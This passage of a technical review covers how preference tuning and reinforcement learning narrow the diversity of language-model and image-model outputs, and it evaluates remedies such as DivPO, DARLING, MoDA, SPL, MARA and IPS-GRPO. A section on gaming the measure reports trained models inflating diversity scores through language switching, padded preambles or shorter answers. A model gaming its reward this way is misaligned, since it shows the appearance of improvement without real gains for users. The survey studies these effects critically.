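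Models trained with reinforcement learning scored 2.49 standard deviations above SFT models from the same family. DPO models scored 0.39 standard deviations above SFT models, which was not statistically significant. Among valid programs only, the reinforcement learning result reversed, and those models repeated themselves more than SFT models by 3.12 standard deviations. They had scored higher overall because they wrote many more valid programs.

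A made-up example shows how both results can hold. Suppose that out of 32 samples, an SFT model writes 18 valid programs, 12 of them distinct, and a preference-tuned model writes 29, 14 of them distinct. Someone who takes only 32 samples gets more distinct valid programs from the tuned model. But someone who can discard invalid programs automatically could keep sampling the SFT model until it had also written 29 valid ones. At the same rate of repetition, about 19 of those would be distinct.

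The validity test was also lenient, since a program only had to run. Two programs would count as different if one just added 1 to the other's result, though few users would see them as two ideas.

For creative writing, the researchers replaced the pass-or-fail test with grades from a language model. Each pair of stories scored

$$\text{quality}_1 \times \text{quality}_2 \times (1 - \text{similarity}).$$

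Preference-tuned models again scored higher than SFT models, by 1.54 standard deviations, but they scored 2.39 lower on dissimilarity alone. The formula lets higher quality offset lower dissimilarity. Two stories with quality 0.6 and similarity 0.4 score 0.216, while two with quality 0.9 and similarity 0.7 score 0.243, although the second pair is only half as dissimilar. A user who wants one good story may be happy with that tradeoff, but the higher score doesn't show that the tuned model kept the variety of its good stories.

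In a related argument, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) claimed that a tuned model gathers into one answer the information that a base model spreads over many samples. Suppose ten base-model replies each suggest a different Mother's Day gift, and every tuned reply lists all ten. An embedding network would rate the tuned replies as identical, even though the user still gets every suggestion.

This could explain much of the loss on requests for advice or information, but not the loss where one answer has no room for the others. A story can't contain all the other stories the model might have told, and a request for one tree allows only one answer. Summaries also leave little room, and on CNN/DailyMail news articles, Karouzos and colleagues found that the mean embedding distance fell from 0.279 for the base model to 0.072 for Instruct. Even for factual answers, the explanation has limits. Wright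 and colleagues counted distinct claims, so a long answer got credit for every claim it included, but the models still covered less than a web search. However, they didn't test the explanation directly by comparing tuned models with their base models.

### Too varied as well as too uniform

A fall in diversity can also be an improvement if the model was too varied to begin with. To check for this, Skobelev and colleagues used their collision ratio, which is above 1 when a model is less varied than people and below 1 when it is more varied. They call a ratio below 1 over-dispersion.

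Suppose 90% of people answer yes to a question and 10% answer no. Two people agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. A model that answers at random agrees with itself half the time, so the ratio of its agreement to theirs is 0.5/0.82, or 0.61. It is more varied than people only because it hasn't learned how they answer.

Random errors in training push the other way on average. If people are evenly divided, two of them agree half the time. A model that learns 60:40 from one sample of people and 40:60 from another agrees with itself 52% of the time in both cases. Skobelev and colleagues write the expected ratio as

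$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{\text{variance} + \|b\|^2 + 2\,p \cdot b}{C(p)},$$

where $p$ holds the human probabilities, $b$ is the model's average error in each of them and $C(p)$ is the human collision probability. The variance between training runs and the squared error can only raise the ratio. The last term can be negative, as it is when the model gives too little probability to popular answers, and can then outweigh the others.

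The researchers gave four small instruction-tuned models questions from three large opinion surveys, along with a description of the respondent's demographic group. They compared the effective number of choices among people in each group with the effective number from the model. The median ratio of human to model choices was between 1.6 and 2.9 for three of the models and close to 1 for the fourth. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four models had median ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer answers could make the ratio worse, and the fourth model's rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

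A ratio of 1 doesn't mean that the model gives the right answers. In the 90:10 example, a model that answers no 90% of the time has a ratio of 1.

The same four models also wrote programs for problems that people had solved, and the researchers compared the programs' structure. The median ratio of model variety to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with two models more varied than people and two less. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four ratios towards 1. But the human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while a model's program only had to parse as Python. Wrong programs may therefore have added to the variety of the two more varied models, as they did for the base model on HumanEval.

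These results show that imitation can raise diversity when it is too low and reduce it when it is too high, if there are enough human answers to imitate. Surveys easily provide enough because thousands of people answer the same question, but most story prompts have few human stories to learn from.

### When measures disagree

A single diversity score can also hide which answers a model has lost. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared model outputs with material written by teaching experts. Further training and prompting for variety could raise the diversity scores while the outputs concentrated even more on teaching practices the models already overused.

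Different measures can also give different results for the same answers. On PRISM, the set of questions about contested values, Karouzos and colleagues found that mean embedding distance fell by 78% in both the Think and Instruct lines. They also used a classifier that judges whether answers contradict each other, where 1 is neutral and higher scores mean more contradiction. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers had become much more alike in embedding space but still leaned slightly toward contradiction. The researchers couldn't tell whether that reflected a range of views or inconsistency.

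*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* tested 25 measures, covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity correlated with the ratings of meaning at 0.42 but did not correlate significantly with the ratings of form. Using the same embedding network to match the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation with meaning to 0.61.

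The choice of measure changes how alike different models seem. The paper compares the average distance between two models' answers with the distance within one model and the distance between random answers to any prompt:

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{within}}}.$$

$N$ is 1 when another model's answer is as close as a second answer from the same model, and 0 when it is no closer than a random answer. Across 18 recent models, $N$ was 0.91 for embeddings of whole answers, 0.81 for sentence matching, 0.34 for BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, and 0.10 for the way answers end. The models are nearly interchangeable when compared by embeddings, but a reader could often tell them apart by how their answers end.

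The trend over time also depends on the measure. The paper followed five families of open-weight models from 2024 to 2026. Embedding distance between families fell by 10%, but distance measured by sentence matching rose by 9.6%. The distance between families changed significantly on 21 measures and increased on 14 of them. Much of the largest change was in opening and closing phrases, which are weak evidence about the range of ideas, but the sentence-matching result suggests that content also diverged.

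The measures agreed more within a single model, where answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. The researchers had removed irrelevant and incomplete answers from every model's output, so this increase in similarity can't be due to newer models giving fewer of them. Differences in size and architecture between releases might explain it, because the families didn't offer matching models every year.

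## Trials that reward a model for being different

If training on a plain score makes a model repeat itself, adding credit for variety and changing nothing else should prevent the repetition. That result alone wouldn't prove the plain score was the cause, because the credit could also reverse repetition left over from supervised fine-tuning. The most informative trials therefore compare three models: the one before training, one trained on the plain score, and one trained the same way with credit for variety. A score based on a single output can't reward variety, so the credit has to depend on what else the model produces.

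### Pairing rare winners with common losers

When developers build DPO pairs from a model's own outputs, they often sample several answers and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept the DPO loss and changed the choice of pairs. Their method, DivPO, has three steps for each prompt:

1. Sample a pool of answers from the model and score them with a reward model.
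2. Put the answers near the top of the score range in one set and those near the bottom in another. A setting $\rho$ fixes how much of the range each set covers.
3. Pair the rarest answer in the top set, as the winner, with the commonest answer in the bottom set, as the loser.

If the scores run from 0 to 10 and $\rho$ is 30%, the top set contains answers that score 7 or more, and the bottom set contains answers that score 3 or less. At $\rho = 0$ the method is ordinary DPO. An answer counts as rare if the model gives it a low probability, if its words are uncommon in the pool, or if another language model picks it as the most different.

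In one test, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Every answer in the right format earned a reward of 1, so DivPO chose both winners and losers from the valid answers by rarity alone. The researchers added pairs of valid and invalid answers to teach the format. To measure diversity, they sampled 10,000 outputs per model and divided the number of different names, cities and occupations by the number of valid outputs. When training used fresh samples from the current model, DPO averaged 8.5% and DivPO 54.1%. More than 99% of both models' outputs were valid, and a separate reward model scored the two models' outputs about equally.

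The model before training scored 24.1%, but only 46% of its outputs were valid, and smaller samples contain fewer repeats. It produced about 1,100 different values per attribute. DPO produced about 850 with fresh samples and about 2,000 with a fixed set of pairs, while DivPO with fresh samples produced about 5,400. So plain DPO didn't always reduce the number of different valid answers, but rewarding rarity increased it several times.

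The paper's summary also reports a 74.6% increase in "story diversity", a figure from a task in which the model lists five words that could appear in a story with a given title. At $\rho = 30\%$, DivPO's lists contained 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's and had a 6.4% lower reward. The researchers then gave the lists to the original Llama model, which wrote a one-paragraph story from each. The stories based on DivPO's lists had only 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's, with a 2.3% lower reward.

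### Giving unusual stories more weight

DivPO discards most of the pool. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) keep the pairs and change how much each one counts. They calculate each story's deviation, which is how much it differs from the other stories for the same prompt. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, they measure this by the cosine distance between embeddings, in one version for meaning and in another for style. In the DPO version, they multiply the usual loss for each pair by the winner's deviation, so a story gets credit for being unusual only if it won its comparison. A pair whose winner has a deviation of 0.6 is weighted twice as heavily as one whose winner has a deviation of 0.3.

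*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* used training data from a Reddit writing forum. Its best model, with 8 billion parameters, wrote stories about as varied as the human-written ones and similar in quality to those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. In a human evaluation, judges found the model's stories more diverse than those of a model trained with ordinary DPO in 62% of comparisons and less diverse in 26%, with no significant difference in quality. Quality fell when there were four or fewer stories per prompt, but setting a minimum deviation or using only high-quality stories fixed this.

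Both methods can only promote rare answers that are already in the data. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) look for more such answers in the pretrained model. They have the tuned model rewrite the pretrained model's responses. Then they remove unsafe or poor ones and build DPO pairs that favour valid answers unlike those already selected.

### DARLING: quality multiplied by difference

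Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put the credit into the reward itself. Their method, DARLING, samples a group of answers to one prompt. A classifier trained on human judgements decides which answers are equivalent in meaning. Each answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its reward is its quality multiplied by that share:

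$$r_i^{\text{new}} = r_i \times \frac{\text{number of other answers that differ from } y_i}{n-1}.$$

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming. Three make the same pun on "bug" and each have a quality of 0.9, while the fourth uses a different idea and has a quality of 0.6. DARLING calculates the advantage by subtracting the group's average reward but, unlike standard GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. The table leaves out that division in both cases to make them comparable.

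| | Quality | Share of others that differ | New reward | Advantage from quality alone | Advantage with DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three "bug" jokes | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.3 | +0.075 | −0.075 |
| The different joke | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.225 | +0.225 |

DARLING makes the other joke more likely and the puns less likely, while training on quality alone would do the reverse. DARLING would also favor any other joke that differed from the puns and had a quality above 0.3, a third of theirs, so it can promote a mediocre answer because it is rare. If all four jokes made the same pun, every reward would be 0 and the group would provide no training signal.

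GX-Chen and colleagues objected that this kind of product can favour a policy that is often wrong. That is true of its average value, but the training update is safer than the objection suggests, because GRPO credits each answer only with its own reward. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem earns 0, so its advantage is never positive. If all four answers are right and three use the same method, the advantages are −0.17 for those three and +0.5 for the other. Standard GRPO would give no signal in that case.

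Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real users' chats, using a reward model to score quality. The table shows the win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, as judged by GPT-4o. It also shows the average number of answers with different meanings per NoveltyBench prompt.

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
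| GRPO on quality alone | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| The same without division by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| DARLING with the division | 51.6% | 3.35 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Training on the plain score removed more than half of the distinct answers, while the same training with credit for difference kept them all. The fairest comparison, between the two rows without division by the standard deviation, shows that the credit accounts for nearly all of the gain in variety and 2.6 of the 6.5 points by which DARLING's win rate exceeds ordinary GRPO's. The division magnifies small differences in reward, including errors, which may be why removing it helped. On a set of hard prompts, DARLING did slightly worse than GRPO (31.1% versus 33.9%), a difference within the margin of error.

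The classifier in the reward learned from the same human annotations as the one NoveltyBench uses to count distinct answers. This weakens the results, because a policy could learn to satisfy both classifiers without being more useful. In one example, a user asks for a single suggestion of where to buy a leather wallet, without the reasoning. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model names Amazon in all four of its answers. After DARLING training, it names three different shops in four answers, but adds a sentence or more of reasons to each answer.

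For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained a new classifier on labels from a language model to classify pairs of solutions as equivalent or not. The table gives averages over four competition benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| GRPO | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| GRPO with credit for unusual wording | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| DARLING | 26.9% | 61.0% |

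GRPO slightly raised pass@128 in this experiment, unlike in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, so DARLING's gain did not come from reversing a drop caused by GRPO. Li and colleagues attribute this gain to wider exploration during training. With a 14-billion-parameter model, DARLING beat GRPO by 1.9 points in pass@1 and 10.2 points in pass@128.

### Discounting redundant answers

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, divide each reward by one plus the answer's total similarity to the rest of the group:

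$$r_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{r_i}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(e_i, e_j)}.$$

If the three "bug" jokes had a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to the fourth, this method would multiply their rewards by 1/3 and the fourth's by 1, just as DARLING does. Real embeddings separate answers to the same prompt less clearly. Schaeffer and colleagues found typical similarities of about 0.7 between different ideas. If the three puns had a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.7 to the fourth joke, the factors would be 0.28 for each pun and 0.32 for the fourth joke, so the method would barely discourage repetition.

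On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustment raised average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks from 54.8% to 56.7% with GRPO, and from 56.0% to 58.2% with a variant of GRPO. Some gains on individual benchmarks represent only a few problems. On AIME 2024, for example, the 6.7-point gain with GRPO is two problems out of 30. These figures are for single attempts, so they can't show whether the solutions became more varied.

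### Rewarding surprise

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for each token to the usual reward and KL penalty. A small network learns to predict the language model's next internal state from its current state and the token it chooses. The network's prediction error becomes the bonus, except that the bonus is zero if the model chose its most likely token. The bonus shrinks as the network gets better at predicting a kind of text.

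The researchers fine-tuned four models to summarise Reddit posts, then compared ordinary RLHF with RLHF with a curiosity bonus. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, ordinary RLHF lowered n-gram diversity from 0.404 to 0.213, and the bonus brought it back to 0.284. Ordinary RLHF also raised average embedding similarity from 0.538 to 0.702, and the bonus reduced it to 0.672. The bonus restored 37% of the lost variety in wording but only 18% of the lost variety in meaning. Across all four models, it restored 8% to 51% for wording and 6% to 18% for meaning. Reward-model scores were as high as with ordinary RLHF or higher.

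Sun and colleagues also tested an earlier method that rewards low similarity between whole outputs, measured by shared words and embeddings. In three of the four models, outputs had more similar embeddings with this method than with ordinary RLHF, even though it rewarded less similar ones.

### Numbered roles

DARLING and the curiosity bonus make variety a permanent part of the model's behavior. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method, MoDA, that makes it optional. During training, the system prompt assigns the model one of six numbered roles, such as "You are role 3", and the model writes one answer to the same question in each role. An answer earns credit for its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five, but only if its quality score passes a threshold based on five answers from the original model. Penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and mentioning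 the role. As with the random seeds discussed earlier, the variety comes from the input, but nobody has to decide in advance which answer belongs to which role. A user who wants a single answer can leave the role out.

The title refers to a test in which the trained model named 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers, compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. On open-ended requests, with the model's reasoning switched off, mean embedding distance rose from 0.132 to 0.482. The researchers also trained models with DivPO, which reached 0.274, and with two versions of DARLING, which reached 0.185 and 0.203. Li and colleagues found the opposite order for DivPO and DARLING on Llama, so the ranking of these methods seems to depend on the model and the training set-up.

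The researchers ran further trials to separate the effect of the roles from that of the reward. Training with the six roles on quality alone made the answers less varied than those of the untrained model with the same role prompts. With the full reward, the distance between answers was 77% higher than with role prompts alone. Rewarding only difference produced the most variety, but accuracy collapsed when the roles were in use. These results support the view that the plain score reduces variety, and they show why a variety term needs a check on quality.

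MoDA also raised average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks from 62.9% to 73.2%. Some gains are so large that better answer formatting is a likely cause. For example, with a different starting model, GLM-4-9B, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 21.8% to 84.9%. The benchmarks measure single answers without a role, so they don't show whether the varied answers are good.

### Correcting the score for images

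Image generators lose variety in a similar way. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025, presented at CVPR 2026), Chen, Hu and colleagues studied FLUX, a model that makes images from text. After training on HPS-v2.1, a reward model based on human preferences, FLUX tended to produce nearly identical faces and a single glossy style, which the researchers call preference mode collapse.

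The researchers wrote 3,200 prompts that ask for particular faces, styles, layouts and lighting, then measured how widely the images varied. The test measures variety across prompts, so a narrow range of images means the model is ignoring part of what the user asked for. In the table, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO are existing methods for training image models on a reward, and D²-Align is the researchers' remedy. Lower numbers mean more variety in the faces column, and higher numbers mean more variety in the next three.

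| Model | Faces | Styles | Layouts | Lighting and tone | HPS-v2.1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| D²-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 |

D²-Align changes the reward but adds no term for variety. HPS-v2.1 scores an image by the similarity between its embedding and the prompt's. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowered the inflated scores of glossy images. Instead of choosing such words by hand, they learn a vector that shifts the prompt's embedding. They keep the generator fixed while learning the vector, then train the generator on the shifted score.

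A corrected score for single images was enough to prevent the narrowing, which suggests that a bias in the reward model caused much of it. But the researchers choose the vector so that images from the fixed generator score highly, so the corrected score may partly work by keeping the model close to where it started, as a KL penalty does.

### Gaming the measure

A model can raise its diversity score without giving users more choice. When Li and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with a count of unusual four-token sequences, the mathematics model often switched languages or added remarks about how hard the problem was. On writing tasks, the same reward produced 3.59 distinct answers per prompt, compared with 5.49 for DARLING, though judges rated the two about equally for quality.

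A model can also raise its diversity score by writing shorter answers, since short texts repeat fewer phrases. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) addresses this by matching the lengths of the two answers in each preference pair. Training on 3,000 such pairs increased variety in wording and meaning, with small losses or gains in quality.

MoDA's quality threshold also left loopholes. The GLM model learned to begin its answers with needless preambles, because the reward model gave long responses higher scores. Its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to about 2.7, and removing the preambles raised it only to 3.3. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, training raised the mean distance between its answers to open-ended requests to 0.91. That is about the distance Jiang and colleagues found between responses to randomly paired requests, although they used a different embedding network. The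 same training lowered the model's quality score on NoveltyBench from 4.90 to 3.39.

Answers can also count as different under the chosen measure and still share a pattern. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original Qwen3-8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. After MoDA training, the six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contain "night": *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

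### Collapse onto a few opposite points

Some variety terms have a blind spot that follows from their formula. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ProteinZero*, train a model to design amino-acid sequences that fold into a given shape, and penalise the average cosine similarity between the designs' embeddings. If each embedding $Z$ has length 1 and $Z'$ is an independent second draw, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(Z, Z')] = \big\|\mathbb{E}[Z]\big\|^2.$$

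The penalty therefore depends only on the average embedding. Wang and colleagues note that it may not stop a model from collapsing onto a few kinds of output whose embeddings cancel out. Suppose a batch of six contains three copies of one design and three of another, and the two designs have opposite embeddings. The average embedding is zero, so the batch gets the best diversity score possible for six designs. MoDA's distance to the nearest neighbour would be 0 for all six, because each has an exact copy. Embeddings of real texts seldom point in opposite directions, so exact cancellation is unlikely for language models. But the average similarity also falls quickly when outputs split into just a few unrelated groups, as the earlier table of diversity measures showed. Wang and colleagues also derive a minimum level of variety from their diversity score, but it never guarantees more than two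 effective choices.

It also matters whether the diversity term is part of the reward or a separate loss. In *ProteinZero*, adding diversity to the reward lowered the success rate for short proteins to 78.7%, from 84.5% before training. Using the same measure as a separate loss raised it to 90.1%. However, that loss uses embeddings from the model being trained, so training could push the embeddings apart without changing the designs. As a check, the researchers measured how often the sequences differed, position by position. This figure rose from 0.281 before training to 0.306, so the designs did become somewhat more varied.

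### Patterns that the measures miss

Lexical and embedding measures can also overlook the structure of a story. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper at a 2026 workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, found that emotional arcs (how the mood changes during a story) and types of opening became less varied even when the training method was designed to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that the preference signal implicitly favours certain arcs and openings, and that training amplifies this bias. Rewarding variety in embeddings would not correct the bias if stories with the same arc can still have very different embeddings.

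## Trials that change which distribution is aimed at

Unlike DARLING, which adds a measure of difference to the score, the methods in this section start from an ordinary score for each answer and change the target distribution, the one that perfect training would produce. Under the standard KL penalty, the target keeps the reference model's imbalance between equally scored answers and, when $\beta$ is small, turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. These methods try to remove one or both effects. We can compare them using the earlier example, in which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 to two good answers, A and B, and 0.1 to a bad answer, C.

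### Matching how often people prefer each answer

If 51% of people prefer one answer to another, training on reward alone produces a model that always gives the first. Xiao and colleagues want the model to give the two answers 51% and 49% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means aiming at

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}.$$

They call this preference matching. Standard RLHF doesn't achieve it even at $\beta = 1$, because its target also depends on the reference model's odds. If people are evenly split between two answers and the reference model gives one 99 times as often as the other, the trained model will too. A smaller $\beta$ also amplifies the majority's preference. In the extreme case, called preference collapse, the minority's answer practically disappears.

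Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses and found that the reference model usually gave nearly all of a pair's combined probability to one response. They suggest length may be the reason, because a text's probability falls roughly exponentially as it gets longer. If so, much of the imbalance is between short and long texts, not between opinions.

To find a penalty that gives the target they want, they add a term $R(\pi(y))$ to each output's reward. At the optimum, $r + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi)$ is the same for every output. Preference matching requires $r = \log \pi$ plus a constant, so the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$ must be $-\log\pi$ plus a constant. Integrating gives

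$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The terms with $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't affect which policy is best, so they drop out and leave an entropy bonus with a weight of 1 and no reference model.

With scores of 1, 1 and 0, this target gives A and B 42% each and C 16%. As with the entropy bonus, there are so many bad texts that together they can get most of the probability. When Xiao and colleagues trained the small model OPT-1.3B this way, it failed to write natural text. Its perplexity, roughly the effective number of choices per token, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF.

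Their practical version therefore applies the entropy term only where the reference probability is above a threshold, and the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. They tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. A response of 200 tokens almost never has a probability that high, so the rule presumably works token by token. Their theorem is about whole responses and doesn't cover a token-by-token rule.

The practical version matched the reward model's preferences better without making the outputs more varied. On Llama-2-7B, with a threshold of 0.3, the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57. Entropy also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79, and it was lower than with standard RLHF in all 18 settings reported for the two models.

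Other work changed the divergence. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang et al., 2023) extended DPO to f-divergences, a family that includes both directions of KL. Go and colleagues used the same family in 2023 to fit models to a chosen target. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence leaves the reference model's bias in place. If the reference model makes A twice as likely as B and both get the same score, A is still twice as likely after training.

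### Separate weights for entropy and closeness

The KL penalty rewards entropy and also keeps the policy close to the reference model, with one weight for both. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each its own weight. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)],$$

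and its target is the one given earlier for a KL penalty plus an entropy bonus, with $\alpha$ as the sum of their weights:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives the standard target, and setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives preference matching. In general, the SPL target is the standard one with a temperature of $\alpha/\beta$ applied to whole outputs. The researchers train the model directly on comparisons, using a version of the DPO loss with separate weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

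In their example, 80% of people prefer one of two answers that the reference model finds equally likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, the standard target gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 lowers this only to 99.9%, and raising it to 0.5 lowers it to 94%. Matching the 80:20 split exactly requires $\alpha = 1$. Slocum and colleagues found that values of $\alpha$ between the standard setting and 1 worked best. One possible reason is that raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in their dataset, and much of that disagreement may be error that a model should not reproduce.

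They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model with DPO and with SPL, then sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They compared SPL with DPO at higher token-by-token temperatures, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. SPL gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity for all nine pairs of measures. For six of the nine, it also beat sampling rules that exclude unlikely tokens. Very high values of $\alpha$ lowered quality but, unlike high token temperatures, didn't make most responses nonsensical.

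In mathematics, extra variety lowered performance on easy and medium problems, where ordinary DPO did best with up to 128 attempts per problem. On the hardest school mathematics problems, however, SPL beat ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO at a higher temperature by 4%.

### Raising the reward of rare good answers

SPL reduces the reference model's imbalance but doesn't remove it. MARA, the method that kept a model choosing between 1 and 2, is meant to remove it entirely. GX-Chen and colleagues start from the ratio formula and ask when two answers have the same target probability. The answer is

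$$R(y_2) - R(y_1) = \beta\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)\big).$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, B needs a reward $0.1 \times \log 2$, or about 0.069, higher than A's. MARA adds such bonuses in each batch of samples:

1. Choose a threshold $\tau$, and count every answer with a reward of at least $\tau$ as good.
2. Take as an anchor $z$ the good answer with the highest reference probability.
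3. Replace the reward of each good answer $y$ with $R(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$, and leave the other rewards alone.

The target then gives every good answer the same probability. The original scores no longer matter above the threshold, so small scoring errors between good answers do no harm, but the target also ignores real differences in quality. With a verifiable reward, the threshold is obvious. With a reward model, the researchers use an upper percentile of the sampled rewards, so "good" means good compared with the rest of the batch.

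The equality is between individual texts, so a kind of answer with more good wordings gets more probability in total. For example, a plot with a thousand good wordings gets a hundred times as much as a plot with ten. Longer texts also tend to get larger bonuses, because their reference probabilities are lower.

GX-Chen and colleagues used a reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on real users' chats. They added MARA to RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. In the table, a separate reward model measures quality, and the last column shows the number of answers that differ in function.

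| Model | Quality | Lexical diversity (EAD) | Semantic diversity (embeddings) | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

GX-Chen and colleagues say on their project page that MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality. The quality scores support this, but the evidence on diversity is mixed. Ordinary training had hardly reduced the number of distinct answers, so there was little loss to repair. The forward version raised the number to 4.62, but each count has a standard error of about 0.25, so its lead over GRPO is less than two standard errors if the errors are independent. The reverse version's gain over the untrained model is well within the margin of error.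 Neither version recovered the semantic diversity that ordinary training had removed. The forward version did better than the reverse version, even though the equal-probability condition comes from the reverse penalty, so the derivation doesn't explain its lead.

### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues attribute collapse to the ordinary update, which multiplies each outcome's advantage by its current probability. They cancel that factor by dividing each reward by the outcome's probability, which they treat as a fixed number when calculating the update. They call this inverse probability scaling. The logit of outcome $i$ then changes in proportion to

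$$r_i - p_i \sum_k r_k.$$

The ordinary update changes the logits of A, B and C by +0.06, +0.03 and −0.09, whereas this one changes them by −0.2, +0.4 and −0.2, raising B, the rarer good answer, and lowering A, the more common one. It stops changing them when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, which here means 50% each for A and B and 0% for C. Imitation training on examples drawn in proportion to their rewards would change the logits in the same direction.

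The IPS-GRPO algorithm estimates the probabilities by counting outcomes in each group. If eight samples contain five As, two Bs and one C, the frequencies of A and B are 0.625 and 0.25, so their rewards become 1.6 and 4. The group's average reward is 2, so each A now has a negative advantage even though it is right.

To count outcomes, the method needs a rule for deciding which answers are the same. It also needs rewards with a meaningful zero. If three answers score 1, 1 and 0, their target probabilities are 50%, 50% and 0%, but adding 1 to every score changes these to 40%, 40% and 20%. Bradley–Terry scores from reward models have no natural zero, so the method is better suited to verifiable rewards.

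The best test used HypoSpace, a set of reasoning problems that each have a known, finite list of right answers. Sinha and colleagues measured the share of these answers that the trained model found over many samples. The share rose from 16% with GRPO to 44% with IPS-GRPO for causal graphs that fit the results of experiments, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures that match a view from above, and from 9.5% to 61% for logical rules that fit genetic observations. Wrong answers can't inflate these figures, so they are direct evidence of more variety among right answers.

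The size of the gain depends on the settings. On the causal task, the share ranged from 18% to 44% as the researchers varied the group size and the minimum frequency used in the division. The best combination they tried, groups of 16 with a minimum of 0.2, gave 44%. At that minimum, every outcome that appears three times or fewer in a group gets the same multiplier. On the grid task, the scaling reduced the distance from the target distribution by 89% in two dimensions but only 29% in four.

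### Two trials on molecules

MARA and IPS-GRPO have both been tested in drug design, where a model writes molecules as text. The reward combines how strongly a molecule is predicted to bind to its target with how easily chemists could make it. REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method, was the baseline in both trials. The table shows how many different molecules each method found with a reward above the threshold.

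| Task and threshold | REINVENT in the MARA trial | MARA | REINVENT in the IPS trial | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 | 5,695 | 7,371 |
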